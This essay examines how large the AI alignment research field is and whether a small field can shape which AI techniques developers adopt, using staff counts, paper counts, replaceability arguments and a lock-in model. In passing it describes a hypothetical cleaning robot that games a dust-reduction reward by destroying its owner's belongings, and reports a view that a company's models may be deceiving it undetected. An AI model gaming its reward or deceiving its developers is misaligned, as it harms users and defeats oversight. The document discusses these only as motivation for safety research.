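# Whether a small alignment research effort can shape which AI techniques are adopted

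## How small is alignment research beside the rest of AI research?

Alignment research is the part of artificial intelligence research aimed at making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Few people do it, and many more work on making AI systems more capable. The companies that build these systems choose their methods based on cost and performance as well as safety. Whether alignment researchers can influence those choices depends partly on how few of them there are.

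The developers of a household robot that has to keep a room clean face a choice of this kind. They could write a short formula that rewards the robot for reducing the amount of dust. The formula leaves out nearly everything else the owner cares about, so the robot may throw away an heirloom because it is dusty, or tear open a sofa to get at the dirt in the stuffing. Alternatively, the developers could ask people to judge samples of the robot's behaviour and train it on their judgements. That takes more labour, and the judges can be wrong. If a few alignment researchers get this method to work, the developers might adopt it. They might also keep the formula and patch it, or arrive at the same method themselves a year later because the formula kept failing.

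Adoption means that developers regularly use a method in training, testing or running their main models. A paper can be cited and praised without its method being adopted. The counterfactual effect of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For example, if a robot's developers would have found the method a year later anyway, the effect is one year of better-behaved robots.

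Safety research includes alignment as well as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), tests for dangerous capabilities and protection against misuse. Most available figures count all safety researchers, so they overstate the number who work on alignment. Capabilities research mainly aims to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply.

### Counting people

Estimates of the field's size usually count full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. The estimate for 2022 was about 300 FTEs in technical safety research and another 100 in non-technical work such as policy and governance. A 2023 comparison set those 300 against at least 100,000 machine learning researchers, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. The 100,000 was a guess based on attendance at one conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, which drew 30,000 people in 2021.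 The gap was narrower but still wide inside the leading companies. OpenAI, a company of about 400 people, had about 7 researchers on its scalable alignment team, which worked on how to supervise systems too capable for people to check unaided.

By September 2025 the estimate had risen to 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs, though another version of the same count has 604 and 500. Of the 620, about 120 worked at organisations classified under interpretability and 100 at organisations that test models, which leaves roughly 400 for alignment and everything else. This split is crude because each organisation has only one category, and all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers are counted under interpretability.

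The person who made the count searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then used judgement to estimate a number for each from staff pages, LinkedIn entries and publications. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic safety group, objected that this measures the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It misses academics who work on safety under another name and many Chinese groups, including some that do use the label. Even for the researcher's own centre, the count listed 10 people when 18 would have been closer. The person who made the count accepted the point about labels.

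Other errors inflate the count. The list includes 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice. On balance, the count is probably too low. Another reader noticed that the 2025 revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true technical total was 50 to 100% higher than the estimate.

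The growth rate is even less certain. A curve fitted to the data gives 21% a year for technical FTEs since 2010, but a rise from 300 to 620 in three years would be 27% a year. Part of the discrepancy arises because the count uses each organisation's present staff for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. This inflates the early figures and lowers the estimated growth rate.

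The best staffing figures for 2026 cover only the largest companies. They come from a March Bloomberg column, Olson's (2026) *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, as summarized in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 373 people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. The number ranges from about 200 at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. As Mentat points out, the tally doesn't define a safety role, and someone who removes abusive content does a different job from someone who studies alignment.

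OpenAI's entry shows how much the definition of safety work matters. The 2025 count gave the company 15 technical and 10 non-technical FTEs. Six months later the figure was about 200. OpenAI may have hired in between, but a looser definition accounts for at least part of the eightfold difference.

New people are also entering the field faster than one would guess from the totals. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the field's headcount a year earlier. But fellowships are short training posts, and many fellows will not find a permanent job in the field.

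Companies' publications are a poor substitute for staff lists. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model sort the titles of 59 OpenAI research posts, 86 Anthropic research posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Readers soon pointed out that Finke had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries some of its safety work. More seriously, the companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models, so safety's share of their publications can differ greatly from its share of their work.

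### Counting papers

Counts of conference papers, unlike staff lists, don't depend on what an author's employer calls itself. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) gathered 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They were studying how safety research treats harm to Black communities, so they first had to identify the safety papers. They found 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The sharpest rise was from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Over the six years, they found 2,182 safety papers, about 3% of the corpus.

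A language model sorted the papers using only their titles and abstracts. It first put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Safety meant aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, including help with biological or nuclear weapons. The model kept uncertain cases as candidates. It then reread the candidates and scored how central the concern was to each. Silva and Oduro dropped papers where safety was only a minor concern, which reduced the safety candidates from 3,172 to 2,182.

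To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a model from a different family over samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep in the first pass, and 85% of the time on whether the concern was more than a side note. The 85% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most candidates pass that test and two careless judges would often agree by luck. When the models disagreed on this second question, one of the authors read the abstract and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. The labels are good enough to establish a steep rise but not the exact share, which depends on the definition.

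Only 548 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about alignment training, the supervision of systems that are hard for people to check, or the theory of how goal-directed agents reason. Counting only these lowers the share to 0.8% of the corpus, while including the ethics papers raises the total to 6,408, or 9.2%. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, used a still broader definition, searching publications from 1985 to 2019 for work on fairness, privacy, explanation, robustness and policy as well as alignment. They found thousands of papers from before the year in which Silva and Oduro found 34. The journal with the most technical papers in the 2020 study's results was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and "fuzzy systems" was among the most common keywords, so a lot of the work it counted was far from the alignment of advanced AI.

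The paper count also supports the objection that the headcount missed academics. With 1,282 conference papers and 620 technical FTEs in 2025, each person on the list would account for about two papers. The comparison is loose, because papers usually have several authors and one researcher can sign many of them. But much of the work at companies and nonprofits never goes to a conference, so people outside the headcount probably wrote a good part of these papers.

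### Does ordinary academic work count?

One argument would enlarge the field much further. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay from 2020, starts from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. Most of them have no interest in aligning very advanced systems, but some of their work may help with it. Robustness is an example: a system that random noise can break is both less safe and less useful, so people fix it for either reason. The essay expresses the relevant share of academic work, SR, as

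SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into the safety of present systems. CS is the part of capabilities work that overlaps with present-day safety, and SL is the part of present-day safety work that will also help with far more advanced systems.

To illustrate the formula with invented values, let C be 90%, S 5%, CS 5% and SL 10%. Then SR is 0.0045 + 0.005, or just under 1%, and 1% of 90,000 academics is about 900 people. The essay then treats a unit of this adjacent work as 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of about 170 to 180 dedicated researchers. For comparison, a round-up of the safety literature of 2019 covered about 110 researchers. The essay therefore concludes that academia contributed at least on the same order as the dedicated safety community.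 But the estimate depends heavily on SL. If only 1% of present-day safety work carries over, it falls from about 170 researchers to 17.

The first commenter gave the essay about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. They thought that alignment needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else will seldom solve its central problems. They estimated that dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which implies a much larger discount than 80%. The essay's own examples did not support its case well. It listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a goal from observed behaviour. It then named two pieces of work by the dedicated community from 2019 alone and called both more significant.

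Other readers accepted the overlap but doubted that it mattered. One remarked that nobody would say animal welfare gets plenty of attention because universities are full of people who study animals. Another expected general progress in AI to help alignment less as the field branches out, unless alignment becomes one of its main interests. Readers did not agree on how much to discount research done for other reasons. One commenter thought that working on a relevant topic without the larger problem in mind might make the work 10% less useful, or 98% less useful.

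A reader who had installed AI models in hospital radiology clinics made the opposite objection, that even the essay's count was too low because it left out industry. Models that fail on unfamiliar images are useless to a clinic, so companies have a strong reason to make them robust. The reader also thought that over 90% of research on explaining AI models did very little to show how they work. The essay's author later judged that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

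A researcher's motive matters less for adoption than the critics suppose, because developers can use a method whatever its inventor intended. But if academics would have produced a method anyway, its adoption is not evidence that alignment researchers have influence. The essay therefore gives reason to think that more people work on useful techniques than the headcounts include, but not that the dedicated group is more powerful.

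### How the ratio changes

The same evidence allows many ratios besides the 2023 ratio of 300 to 1. The last column below gives the number of other people or papers for each one counted as safety.

| Who or what counts | Set against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300 technical FTEs, 2022 | 100,000 machine learning researchers | 330 to 1 |
| 620 technical FTEs, 2025 | the same 100,000 | 160 to 1 |
| 620 technical FTEs, 2025 | 169,000, allowing for growth | 270 to 1 |
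| 1,109 FTEs, technical and non-technical, 2025 | 100,000 | 90 to 1 |
| 1,240 technical FTEs, if the count missed half | 100,000 | 80 to 1 |
| 373 safety staff at four companies, 2026 | 11,000 employees | 28 to 1 |
| 548 alignment papers, 2020–2025 | 69,290 papers | 125 to 1 |
| 1,282 safety papers, 2025 | 20,160 papers | 15 to 1 |
| 6,408 safety and ethics papers, 2020–2025 | 69,290 papers | 10 to 1 |

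The row that allows for growth assumes that capabilities research has been expanding by 30 to 40% a year. A reader inferred this rate from OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and from the yearly output of machine learning papers, which has roughly doubled every two years. At 30% a year, 100,000 researchers in 2023 would become 169,000 in 2025. At 40%, they would become 196,000, or about 315 for every safety researcher, and a safety field that had doubled since 2022 would have barely kept pace.

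Counting papers gives a much more encouraging trend, with the ratio of other AI research to alignment research falling from about 200 to 1 in 2020 to 15 to 1 in 2025. The fall is partly due to real growth in academic safety research, and partly to companies publishing useful safety work more readily than the methods behind their best models.

The company figure is probably the most relevant to which techniques are adopted, because the people who train the main models work at these companies. It is still hard to interpret. The 11,000 employees include lawyers and salespeople, so safety staff must be a larger share of researchers than of all employees, but the 373 safety staff include people who do no alignment research. None of the rows comes near the ratio of 1,000 to 1 that some arguments about the field assume. That ratio would require a definition of alignment so strict that only 100 people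 in 100,000 qualified.

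## Why might a small safety effort be lost in the crowd?

Crowding-out is the loss of a small group's influence because a much larger one dilutes, duplicates, ignores or absorbs its work. Being outnumbered does not make a group powerless unless the larger group's activity cancels its own in some way. Each of the four ways is a separate argument with its own premises, so evidence against one may not refute the others.

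The dilution argument is that one team among thousands changes very little because its share of the total work is so small. This follows if progress is the sum of what all teams contribute, the teams contribute roughly equal amounts, and every AI researcher belongs to the same crowd.

Work is replaceable to the extent that others would soon have done it anyway. If a method is useful, developers have a reason to look for it. According to the replaceability argument, alignment researchers who find it first only make it available earlier, because developers would have found it, or one as good, soon enough that the wait would have done little harm.

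The argument that developers won't adopt a safer method starts from the safety tax, the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes with using it. A developer that accepts the tax falls behind competitors that don't. Developers will therefore ignore the method, however well it works, unless the tax falls or regulators, customers or employees make them accept it.

Suppose a company wants a certain amount of safety work to exist and doesn't mind who does it. When a university or a nonprofit does some of that work, the company can do less and spend the savings on capabilities, so the total amount of safety work stays the same. This kind of substitution concerns the amount of effort, not the methods used.

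All of these could happen with the household robot. One more team studying what its owner wants adds little to the work of the thousands of people developing its motors, vision and speech. Its makers would have learned to ask people for their judgements anyway, after the robot broke a few heirlooms. They would refuse any version of the method that made the robot clean half as fast. And if a university published a good breakage test, the makers could close their own testing laboratory.

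### How large is the relevant crowd?

In 2023 an alignment researcher responded to the dilution argument by comparing a safety effort with its own subfield instead of with all of AI. The researcher accepted that AI workers outnumber alignment workers by 1,000 to 1, or about 300,000 to 300. But someone who works on robustness to unusual or hostile inputs has far fewer competitors. Only about 50 papers at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning dealt with robustness in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, so one good paper's worth of work is about a fiftieth of the subfield.

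The crowd is smaller still if we count only work with the same aim. Many of the conference papers offered a simple trick for protecting existing language models against attack. People who expect far more capable AI want robustness that will still hold in such systems. Few others work on that, because most AI researchers don't plan that far ahead. The researcher guessed that this leaves an effective crowd of about 10.

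The researcher also cited a method that had already spread, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a learned prediction of which outputs people prefer. The researcher wondered whether this was a fair example, since RLHF is profitable, but argued that alignment researchers had worked on it before profit-seeking ones did. People disagree about how soon the profit-seeking researchers would have started working on it on their own.

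Only one of these numbers, the 50 papers, comes from anything like a count. The 300,000 and the 300 are round figures, and the 300,000 is three times the estimate behind the 300 to 1 ratio from the same year. The 10 is a judgement about which work matters for systems that nobody has built. The 50 understates the size of the subfield because it covers only one conference. If NeurIPS and ICLR, the two other large machine learning conferences, each accepted as many robustness papers, the year's total would be 150.

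Recent data also suggest a larger crowd in alignment. Silva and Oduro found 548 alignment papers from 2020 to 2025. If the yearly number grew at the same rate as for safety papers as a whole, about 320 of them appeared in 2025. Dividing by five, as the 2023 answer does to get from 50 to 10, gives 64. These papers belong to a different subfield from robustness, but they are closer to what most alignment researchers do.

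If a subfield has N equally productive teams, one more raises its output by at most 1/N. The gain is usually smaller because teams duplicate each other's work and tend to solve the easiest problems first. The table below shows the gain if output grows in proportion to the number of teams, and if it grows only with the square root of that number. The last column gives the time saved in the proportional case on a result that was five years away. One paper a year counts as the work of one team.

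| Teams already at work | Gain from one more team | Gain with square-root returns | Time saved on a five-year result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.9% | 5.5 months |
| 50 | 2% | 1.0% | 5 weeks |
| 64 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 4 weeks |
| 320 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 6 days |

By the same arithmetic, one more worker among 300,000 would bring the result forward by about nine minutes. The dilution argument therefore depends almost entirely on who is counted in the crowd, and the step that helps alignment researchers most, from 50 to 10, has the least evidence. The table also implies that as more people take up alignment, each team's share of the work falls, even though the field as a whole gains influence.

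The researcher meant the answer as a warning, because robustness also helps people who want to build more powerful systems and have no interest in the rest of an alignment strategy. If one more team speeds up the relevant work by 10%, those people benefit too, and alignment researchers can't assume that such side effects will be negligible just because many others are doing the same work.

Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, gives another reason why headcounts can mislead. Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks that nearly all capabilities researchers follow local incentives, so they never seriously consider unconventional strategies. A small group that does consider them can have an outsized influence. This is an insider's impression, not a measurement, but it is a reason to doubt that all teams contribute the same kind of thing, since ten thousand people pursuing the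 same few goals may leave a promising direction unexplored.

Small numbers are a greater handicap in influencing a company's decision than in developing an idea, which a single team can work out and publish without winning a vote. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, gives the example of a dispute inside an AI company that safety-minded staff can win only if they make up half the workforce. If they make up 5%, they have almost no influence on the outcome, rather than a tenth of what they need. The reply therefore recommends recruiting more people before trying to hold leaders to account.

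### What is early arrival worth?

Unlike dilution, replaceability can cancel the effect of even a large contribution. A team might develop an entire method by itself and still have no effect if someone else was about to publish it. The team's effect depends on how much later the method would have appeared without its work.

Suppose a method is worth b a year once developers use it, and alignment researchers make it available t years before anyone else would have. Their counterfactual effect is b × t, because after those t years people would have had the method anyway. For example, if a better way of training household robots prevents $10 million of breakages a year and arrives two years early, the effect of getting it early is worth $20 million, even if developers use the method for fifty years.

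The formula leaves out the chance that nobody else would have found the method. Call that chance p, and let H be the number of years for which the method would stay in use. The expected value is then

b × [(1 − p) × t + p × H]

With t at one year, H at 20 years and p at 10%, the bracket is 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 years. Most of the value comes from the one case in ten where the work was irreplaceable. So dismissing a method as redundant requires being confident that others would have found it, not just thinking it likely.

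Timing can matter in other ways. If a safety method is needed before developers build a dangerous system in 2029, a rival who would have found it in 2032 would have been too late. Early work also gives later researchers something to build on, so one early result can lead to others sooner. And b × t is the wrong formula if arriving early changes which technique is adopted.

A safety method that also makes products better is less likely to depend on a small group of safety researchers, since thousands of other people have a reason to look for it. Some people argue that safety research is generally harder to replace than capabilities research because so few people do it. In their view, someone else would soon make a capabilities researcher's advance, while an alignment researcher's work might otherwise go undone. This is plausible for research with no commercial use.

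Individuals may be harder to replace than the size of the field suggests, even in capabilities research. One participant in the debate pointed out that few people push the frontier forward, and that the best and second-best candidates for such a role often differ greatly. This is also relevant to alignment, where the pool is smaller. But the point concerns hiring, not whether several strong groups are already working on the same idea.

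Adding up the effects of individual alignment groups can badly understate the effect of the field, because if one group hadn't done a piece of work, another alignment group might have done it, rather than someone outside the field. Suppose two alignment groups develop the same method a week apart, three years before any commercial developer would have. The group that publishes first has brought the method forward by a week and the other has changed nothing, but together they have brought it forward by three years.

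### Are profitable methods redundant and unprofitable ones unused?

If a method benefits developers even after subtracting the safety tax, they would have found it themselves. If it leaves them worse off, they won't use it. Either way, alignment researchers don't affect which methods developers use.

This holds only if developers notice profitable methods promptly, and they sometimes don't. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, is easy to implement and improves performance on many tasks. Ngo reports that Janus, an independent researcher, knew of it more than a year before it became mainstream and did not publicize it widely, apparently for fear of speeding up AI. If this second-hand account is right, most developers went at least a year without using an easy and valuable technique.

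A large research budget doesn't prevent such oversights. Around 2018 and 2019, according to Ngo, the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about human-level AI expected it to need some kind of body, and trained systems to control characters in virtual worlds. The company paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. It began building its first large language model in 2020, after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued for the approach. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, still doubted that training a chatbot with human feedback would work, because "just using RL [reinforcement learning] seemed too easy", but the team tried it and it worked.

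Another case gives some support to the replaceability argument. A member of ACS, a small alignment research group, recalled in a comment on Ngo's post that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable. One was to give a model room to think, as a person uses a whiteboard. Another was the "harness", software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. The group published nothing about them, but within about two years the leading companies were using both.

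These cases suggest that developers can overlook a profitable idea for a year or two. They are a poor sample, though, because people remember the ideas that later proved important and nobody can list the profitable ones still being overlooked. On this evidence, t is usually short but well above zero. If a method is worth a great deal each year, bringing it forward by a year or two is a substantial achievement.

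Another problem with the dilemma is that a method can be worth adopting without being worth developing. A method might cost $10 million to develop and then save each of five companies $4 million. All five would adopt it if it were free, but none would pay to develop it, because that company would spend $10 million to save $4 million while its competitors copied the result. Economists call this a problem of appropriability, meaning that a firm can't keep all the benefits of the knowledge it produces. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) explains that this is the usual justification for public support of research.

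A nonprofit or university group can fill that gap because it doesn't need to recover the cost from sales. The gap is narrower for the largest AI companies than for ordinary firms, because saving 1% of their spending could pay for a lot of research, and they can keep a method secret for a time. The gap should be widest for work that is expensive, easy to copy and only modestly useful to each company, which could include a shared test of model behaviour.

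Alignment research may make an unprofitable method profitable. Suppose that using human judgements to train a household robot adds 8% to its cost, but buyers will pay only 5% more for a robot that doesn't break things, so its makers don't use the method. If alignment researchers find a way to get the same result from half as many judgements, the extra cost falls to 4% and the makers gain by adopting it. They had little reason to do that research themselves, since they weren't using the method.

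One way to reduce the cost is to have AI models supply the judgements. Ngo describes how Anthropic's work on "constitutional AI" replaced some human feedback with feedback from a model. The cheaper version may also be less safe, and a lower safety tax helps only if the method still provides enough safety to be worth using. Ngo thinks that Anthropic now relies on AI assistance so heavily that it can't reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it.

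Developers also consider more than a method's direct effect on performance. Employees, customers and governments can make a method worth adopting by making it harder for developers to go without it. The argument that developers won't adopt a method is strongest when the method is expensive, its benefits go to people other than the developer, and nobody is pressing the developer to use it. These conditions can change from one year to the next, so a method isn't necessarily useless because developers are ignoring it now.

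### "Someone else will do it"

People in alignment have used replaceability both to belittle useful work and to justify harmful work. They reason that if another company will build a dangerous system anyway, a careful company does no extra harm by building it first. Ngo argues that this belief has distorted decisions across the field and helped safety-minded researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to speed up AI.

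Ngo's main example is ChatGPT. Ngo was at OpenAI when the company launched it in November 2022, and expects that the team justified the launch by saying that someone else would otherwise do it, but does not clearly remember whether they did. The most likely competitors also employed researchers who said they were motivated by alignment and who defended their own work in the same way.

The problem in the example of the two alignment groups can also arise with harmful actions. Suppose three teams could each launch a risky product, and any one launch would start a race. Each team can truthfully say that its own restraint won't prevent the race if the other two go ahead, but there would be no race if all three held back. The teams can therefore make a bad collective decision by each reasoning that "someone else will do it", even when that is true.

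Some evidence supports the belief that a small safety effort would be lost in the crowd. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* compares companies on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. The reply does not count Meta or xAI among the comparatively responsible companies, so a promise made only by the companies it does count would have left close competitors free to continue.

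But a small gap between companies doesn't show how long the followers would have taken without a leader. Followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff and can see which approaches have paid off. DeepMind turned to large language models partly because someone joined from OpenAI. If OpenAI had not built them, DeepMind might have taken much longer than the visible gap suggests. Anyone who uses the gap to estimate that time in a replaceability argument is likely to underestimate it.

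The dispute over whether safety-minded AI companies should stop is also partly about how much weight to give replaceability. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes the view that these companies must "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness" (SURA) even if the race would continue without them. He prefers a global pause. If that fails, he wants the safety-minded companies that are ahead to pause together for as long as their lead lasts and spend the time on alignment research. The value of this plan depends on the size of the lead, since a six-month lead would allow six months of research on very advanced models.

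Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that the argument for safety-minded companies building a lead amounts to saying "we are the good guys" and accelerating. The argument starts its calculation once the lead exists, so it leaves out the time used up in building it. If these companies have to speed up the whole field to get six months ahead, and competitors learn from them, they may use up more than six months in the process. Neither side has a good estimate of how much time that is.

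Ngo suggests that people choose as if they were deciding for many others in similar positions. A researcher would then ask what happens if everyone with the same reasons joins the race, not just what one more person adds. Ngo compares arguments about marginal effects to plans to sell just before a stock market bubble bursts. In both cases, the outcome depends on other people making the same calculation.

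Ngo concedes that the principle is blunt. A reader of an earlier post in the series asked how far to take it, and whether it means refusing to use ChatGPT. The principle also gives odd results for beneficial work. If ten alignment groups all leave a method to someone else, nobody develops it, but if all ten decide as one to take it on, nine of them duplicate the tenth's work. Groups doing useful work do better to find out what the others are doing, which is easier in a field of hundreds than in one of hundreds of thousands.

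### Does outside safety work let companies do less?

There is little direct evidence on whether AI companies cut their own safety work when others do more. The closest large body of evidence is economists' research on whether public spending on research and development (R&D) displaces private spending. David and colleagues reviewed 35 years of this research, covering some thirty statistical studies. The more careful results tended to show that firms spent more of their own money when public spending rose. There were also clear cases of displacement, and the reviewers called the findings overall "ambivalent".

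The review does not combine the studies into a single estimate. The studies covered different countries, industries and periods, and none came from a properly designed experiment. Many also assumed that public spending was unaffected by the factors that drive private spending, when governments and firms may both put money into a field because it looks promising. The two kinds of spending would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

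The same difficulty would affect any simple comparison in AI. Conference papers on safety have multiplied since 2020, and some companies have built up safety teams over the same period. Better models and growing public concern could have caused both increases, so the pattern doesn't show that outside research encourages companies to do more. Measuring substitution would require a change in outside funding that was unrelated to how urgent or promising safety research looked at the time.

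Even a clear result from the economics would apply only partly to AI safety. Most of the studies concern public money paid to manufacturing firms under contract, whereas universities and nonprofits do much of the outside work on AI safety. David and colleagues found few studies on how research in public or nonprofit laboratories affects private spending. The scale also differs. In the mid-1990s, governments paid for about a third of all R&D in Britain and the United States, so they could easily affect what firms did. A few hundred outside safety researchers are a much smaller group relative to today's AI companies.

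Firms' motives differ too. A manufacturer does R&D for profit, and a public discovery can make its next project more profitable. A company may do safety research for that reason, but also to satisfy regulators, reassure customers or keep its staff. If it only wants to appear careful enough, outside work could help it reach that standard for less money. If outside work reveals a fault that customers care about, the company may have to do more. For example, a public breakage test could lead the household robot's makers to close their own laboratory, or it could lead them to hire engineers because buyers can now compare scores.

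A shortage of researchers could cause displacement even if companies wanted to do more. David and colleagues note that when the supply of people and equipment can't expand, extra funding raises their price. Firms may then spend as much as before and get less research. In AI safety, a new nonprofit that hires ten experienced alignment researchers may take several of them from companies. Training new people eases the shortage, so the growth in fellowships should reduce this kind of displacement if enough fellows become capable researchers and find jobs.

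Companies may offset only part of what an outside group adds. If the group adds E researchers and companies respond by cutting d × E of their own, the net gain is E × (1 − d). With 100 outside researchers and d at 40%, the gain is 60. Substitution makes outside work useless only when d reaches 100%, and harmful only above that, for example if a company used a partnership with a small outside group as an excuse to close a larger team of its own. When public and private spending are complements, d is negative and the gain exceeds 100. The economic evidence leans toward complements for R&D in general, but it can't be used to determine d for AI companies.

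## Can a small early effort decide which technique wins?

If developers would have found a safer method anyway, starting early only brings its benefits forward by a few years. Starting early matters far more if it decides which of two methods developers use for the next twenty years. That can happen when a method becomes more attractive as more people use it, because a small lead then tends to grow. Economists call the result lock-in, where a technique stays dominant because so much already depends on it.

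An AI technique probably gains an advantage as more people use it. Developers write software for a popular method, publish fixes for its faults and train staff who take the skill to their next employer. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), a study of how standard tests steer machine learning research, describes a similar process among researchers. Once a class of models wins recognition, people adapt it to more settings and spend more time tuning it, which improves its results. It then looks better than untuned rivals.

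### A model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled such a contest in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). (Economists usually cite the 1989 version.) Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each takes whichever technology offers the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they all benefit from earlier adoptions of the technology they choose.

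For robots, let A be training on human judgements and B a written formula. Makers of home robots prefer A because an owner's wishes are hard to write down. Makers of warehouse robots prefer B because "put the box on shelf nine" is easy to write down. If n_A makers have already adopted A and n_B have adopted B, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Home-robot maker | a_H + r × n_A | b_H + r × n_B |
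| Warehouse-robot maker | a_W + s × n_A | b_W + s × n_B |

The home maker's natural preference means that a_H is larger than b_H, and the warehouse maker's that b_W is larger than a_W. The gain from each earlier adoption is r for one and s for the other. A warehouse maker goes against its natural preference when a_W + s × n_A is greater than b_W + s × n_B, which rearranges to

n_A − n_B > (b_W − a_W) / s

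So everyone chooses A once A's lead exceeds the warehouse makers' preference gap divided by their gain per adopter. Similarly, everyone chooses B once B's lead exceeds (a_H − b_H) / r.

Until A's lead reaches one of these barriers, makers follow their own preferences, and the lead rises or falls by one with equal probability. Past a barrier, every new maker chooses the leading technique, so its lead can only grow. If makers keep arriving, one technique is certain to win, but even someone who knows all the payoffs can't predict which.

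A's chance of winning is easy to work out. Since the next step is equally likely to go either way, the chance at any given lead is the average of the chances one step above and one step below. It therefore rises in a straight line, from zero at B's barrier to one at A's. If A leads by x, needs a lead of L_A to win, and loses when B leads by L_B, its chance is

(x + L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

### What a few sponsored adoptions buy

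Suppose the preference gap is 2 for both kinds of maker, and each earlier adopter of a technique adds 0.1 to its value. A lead of 20 then adds 2, which cancels the gap. If makers settle ties by joining the leader, the first technique to lead by 20 is locked in. If an alignment group pays for five robot projects that use A and would not otherwise have existed, A starts with a lead of 5, and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 25/40, or 62.5%.

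Safer methods often carry a safety tax. If A costs every maker 1 more, the home makers' gap shrinks to 1 and the warehouse makers' gap grows to 3. B now needs a lead of 10, while A needs 30.

| | A's starting lead | Lead A needs | Lead B needs | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| No tax, five sponsored adoptions | 5 | 20 | 20 | 62.5% |
| Tax of 1 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 25% |
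| Tax of 1, ten sponsored adoptions | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50% |
| Research halves the tax to 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 15 | 37.5% |

Each sponsored adoption offsets 0.1 of the tax, so ten offset a tax of 1. Alignment researchers can therefore help a method either by getting more people to use it or by reducing its tax. In the example, halving the tax helps A as much as five sponsored adoptions.

Each sponsored adoption before lock-in adds 2.5 percentage points to A's chance of winning, whether A is ahead or behind. Persuading a maker who was about to choose B adds 5 points, because B loses an adoption and A gains one. Acting early matters because lock-in may happen before a later effort begins. In the version without a tax, lock-in takes 400 adopters on average, but it can take far fewer or far more.

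| Adopters so far | Chance that the contest is still open | Average value of one sponsored adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 91% | 2.3 points |
| 400 | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.1 points |

Changing the outcome takes far more effort after lock-in. If B leads by 120, home makers won't return to A until B's lead drops below 20, so reopening the contest takes more than 100 sponsored adoptions, even if nobody else adopts B in the meantime. After 101 sponsored adoptions, A still has only a 1 in 40 chance of winning. Arthur similarly warned governments that a small subsidy won't revive a technology that has lost, and that one large enough to revive it may drive out the winner.

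This leverage disappears if earlier adoptions don't affect later adopters. Home makers then always choose A and warehouse makers always choose B, so five sponsored adoptions of A followed by 1,000 ordinary ones would leave A with an expected 50.25% of the market instead of 50%.

### Reactors and keyboards

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* reports that gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. It follows the economist Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) in attributing light water's success largely to factors outside the technology. In Cowan's account, the decisive factor was the United States Navy's development of light-water reactors for submarines. This gave light water a long head start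 when a market for civilian reactors appeared, and it was well established by the time its rivals were ready.

This fits Arthur's model, except that the early effort was not small. The Navy had far more money and engineers than most buyers of power stations. It is also hard to show that light water was the worse technology, because its rivals never had as much development. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for about three decades and then chose a light-water design for Sizewell B, which opened in 1995. Light water may have been better by then, but decades of work on it elsewhere could explain why.

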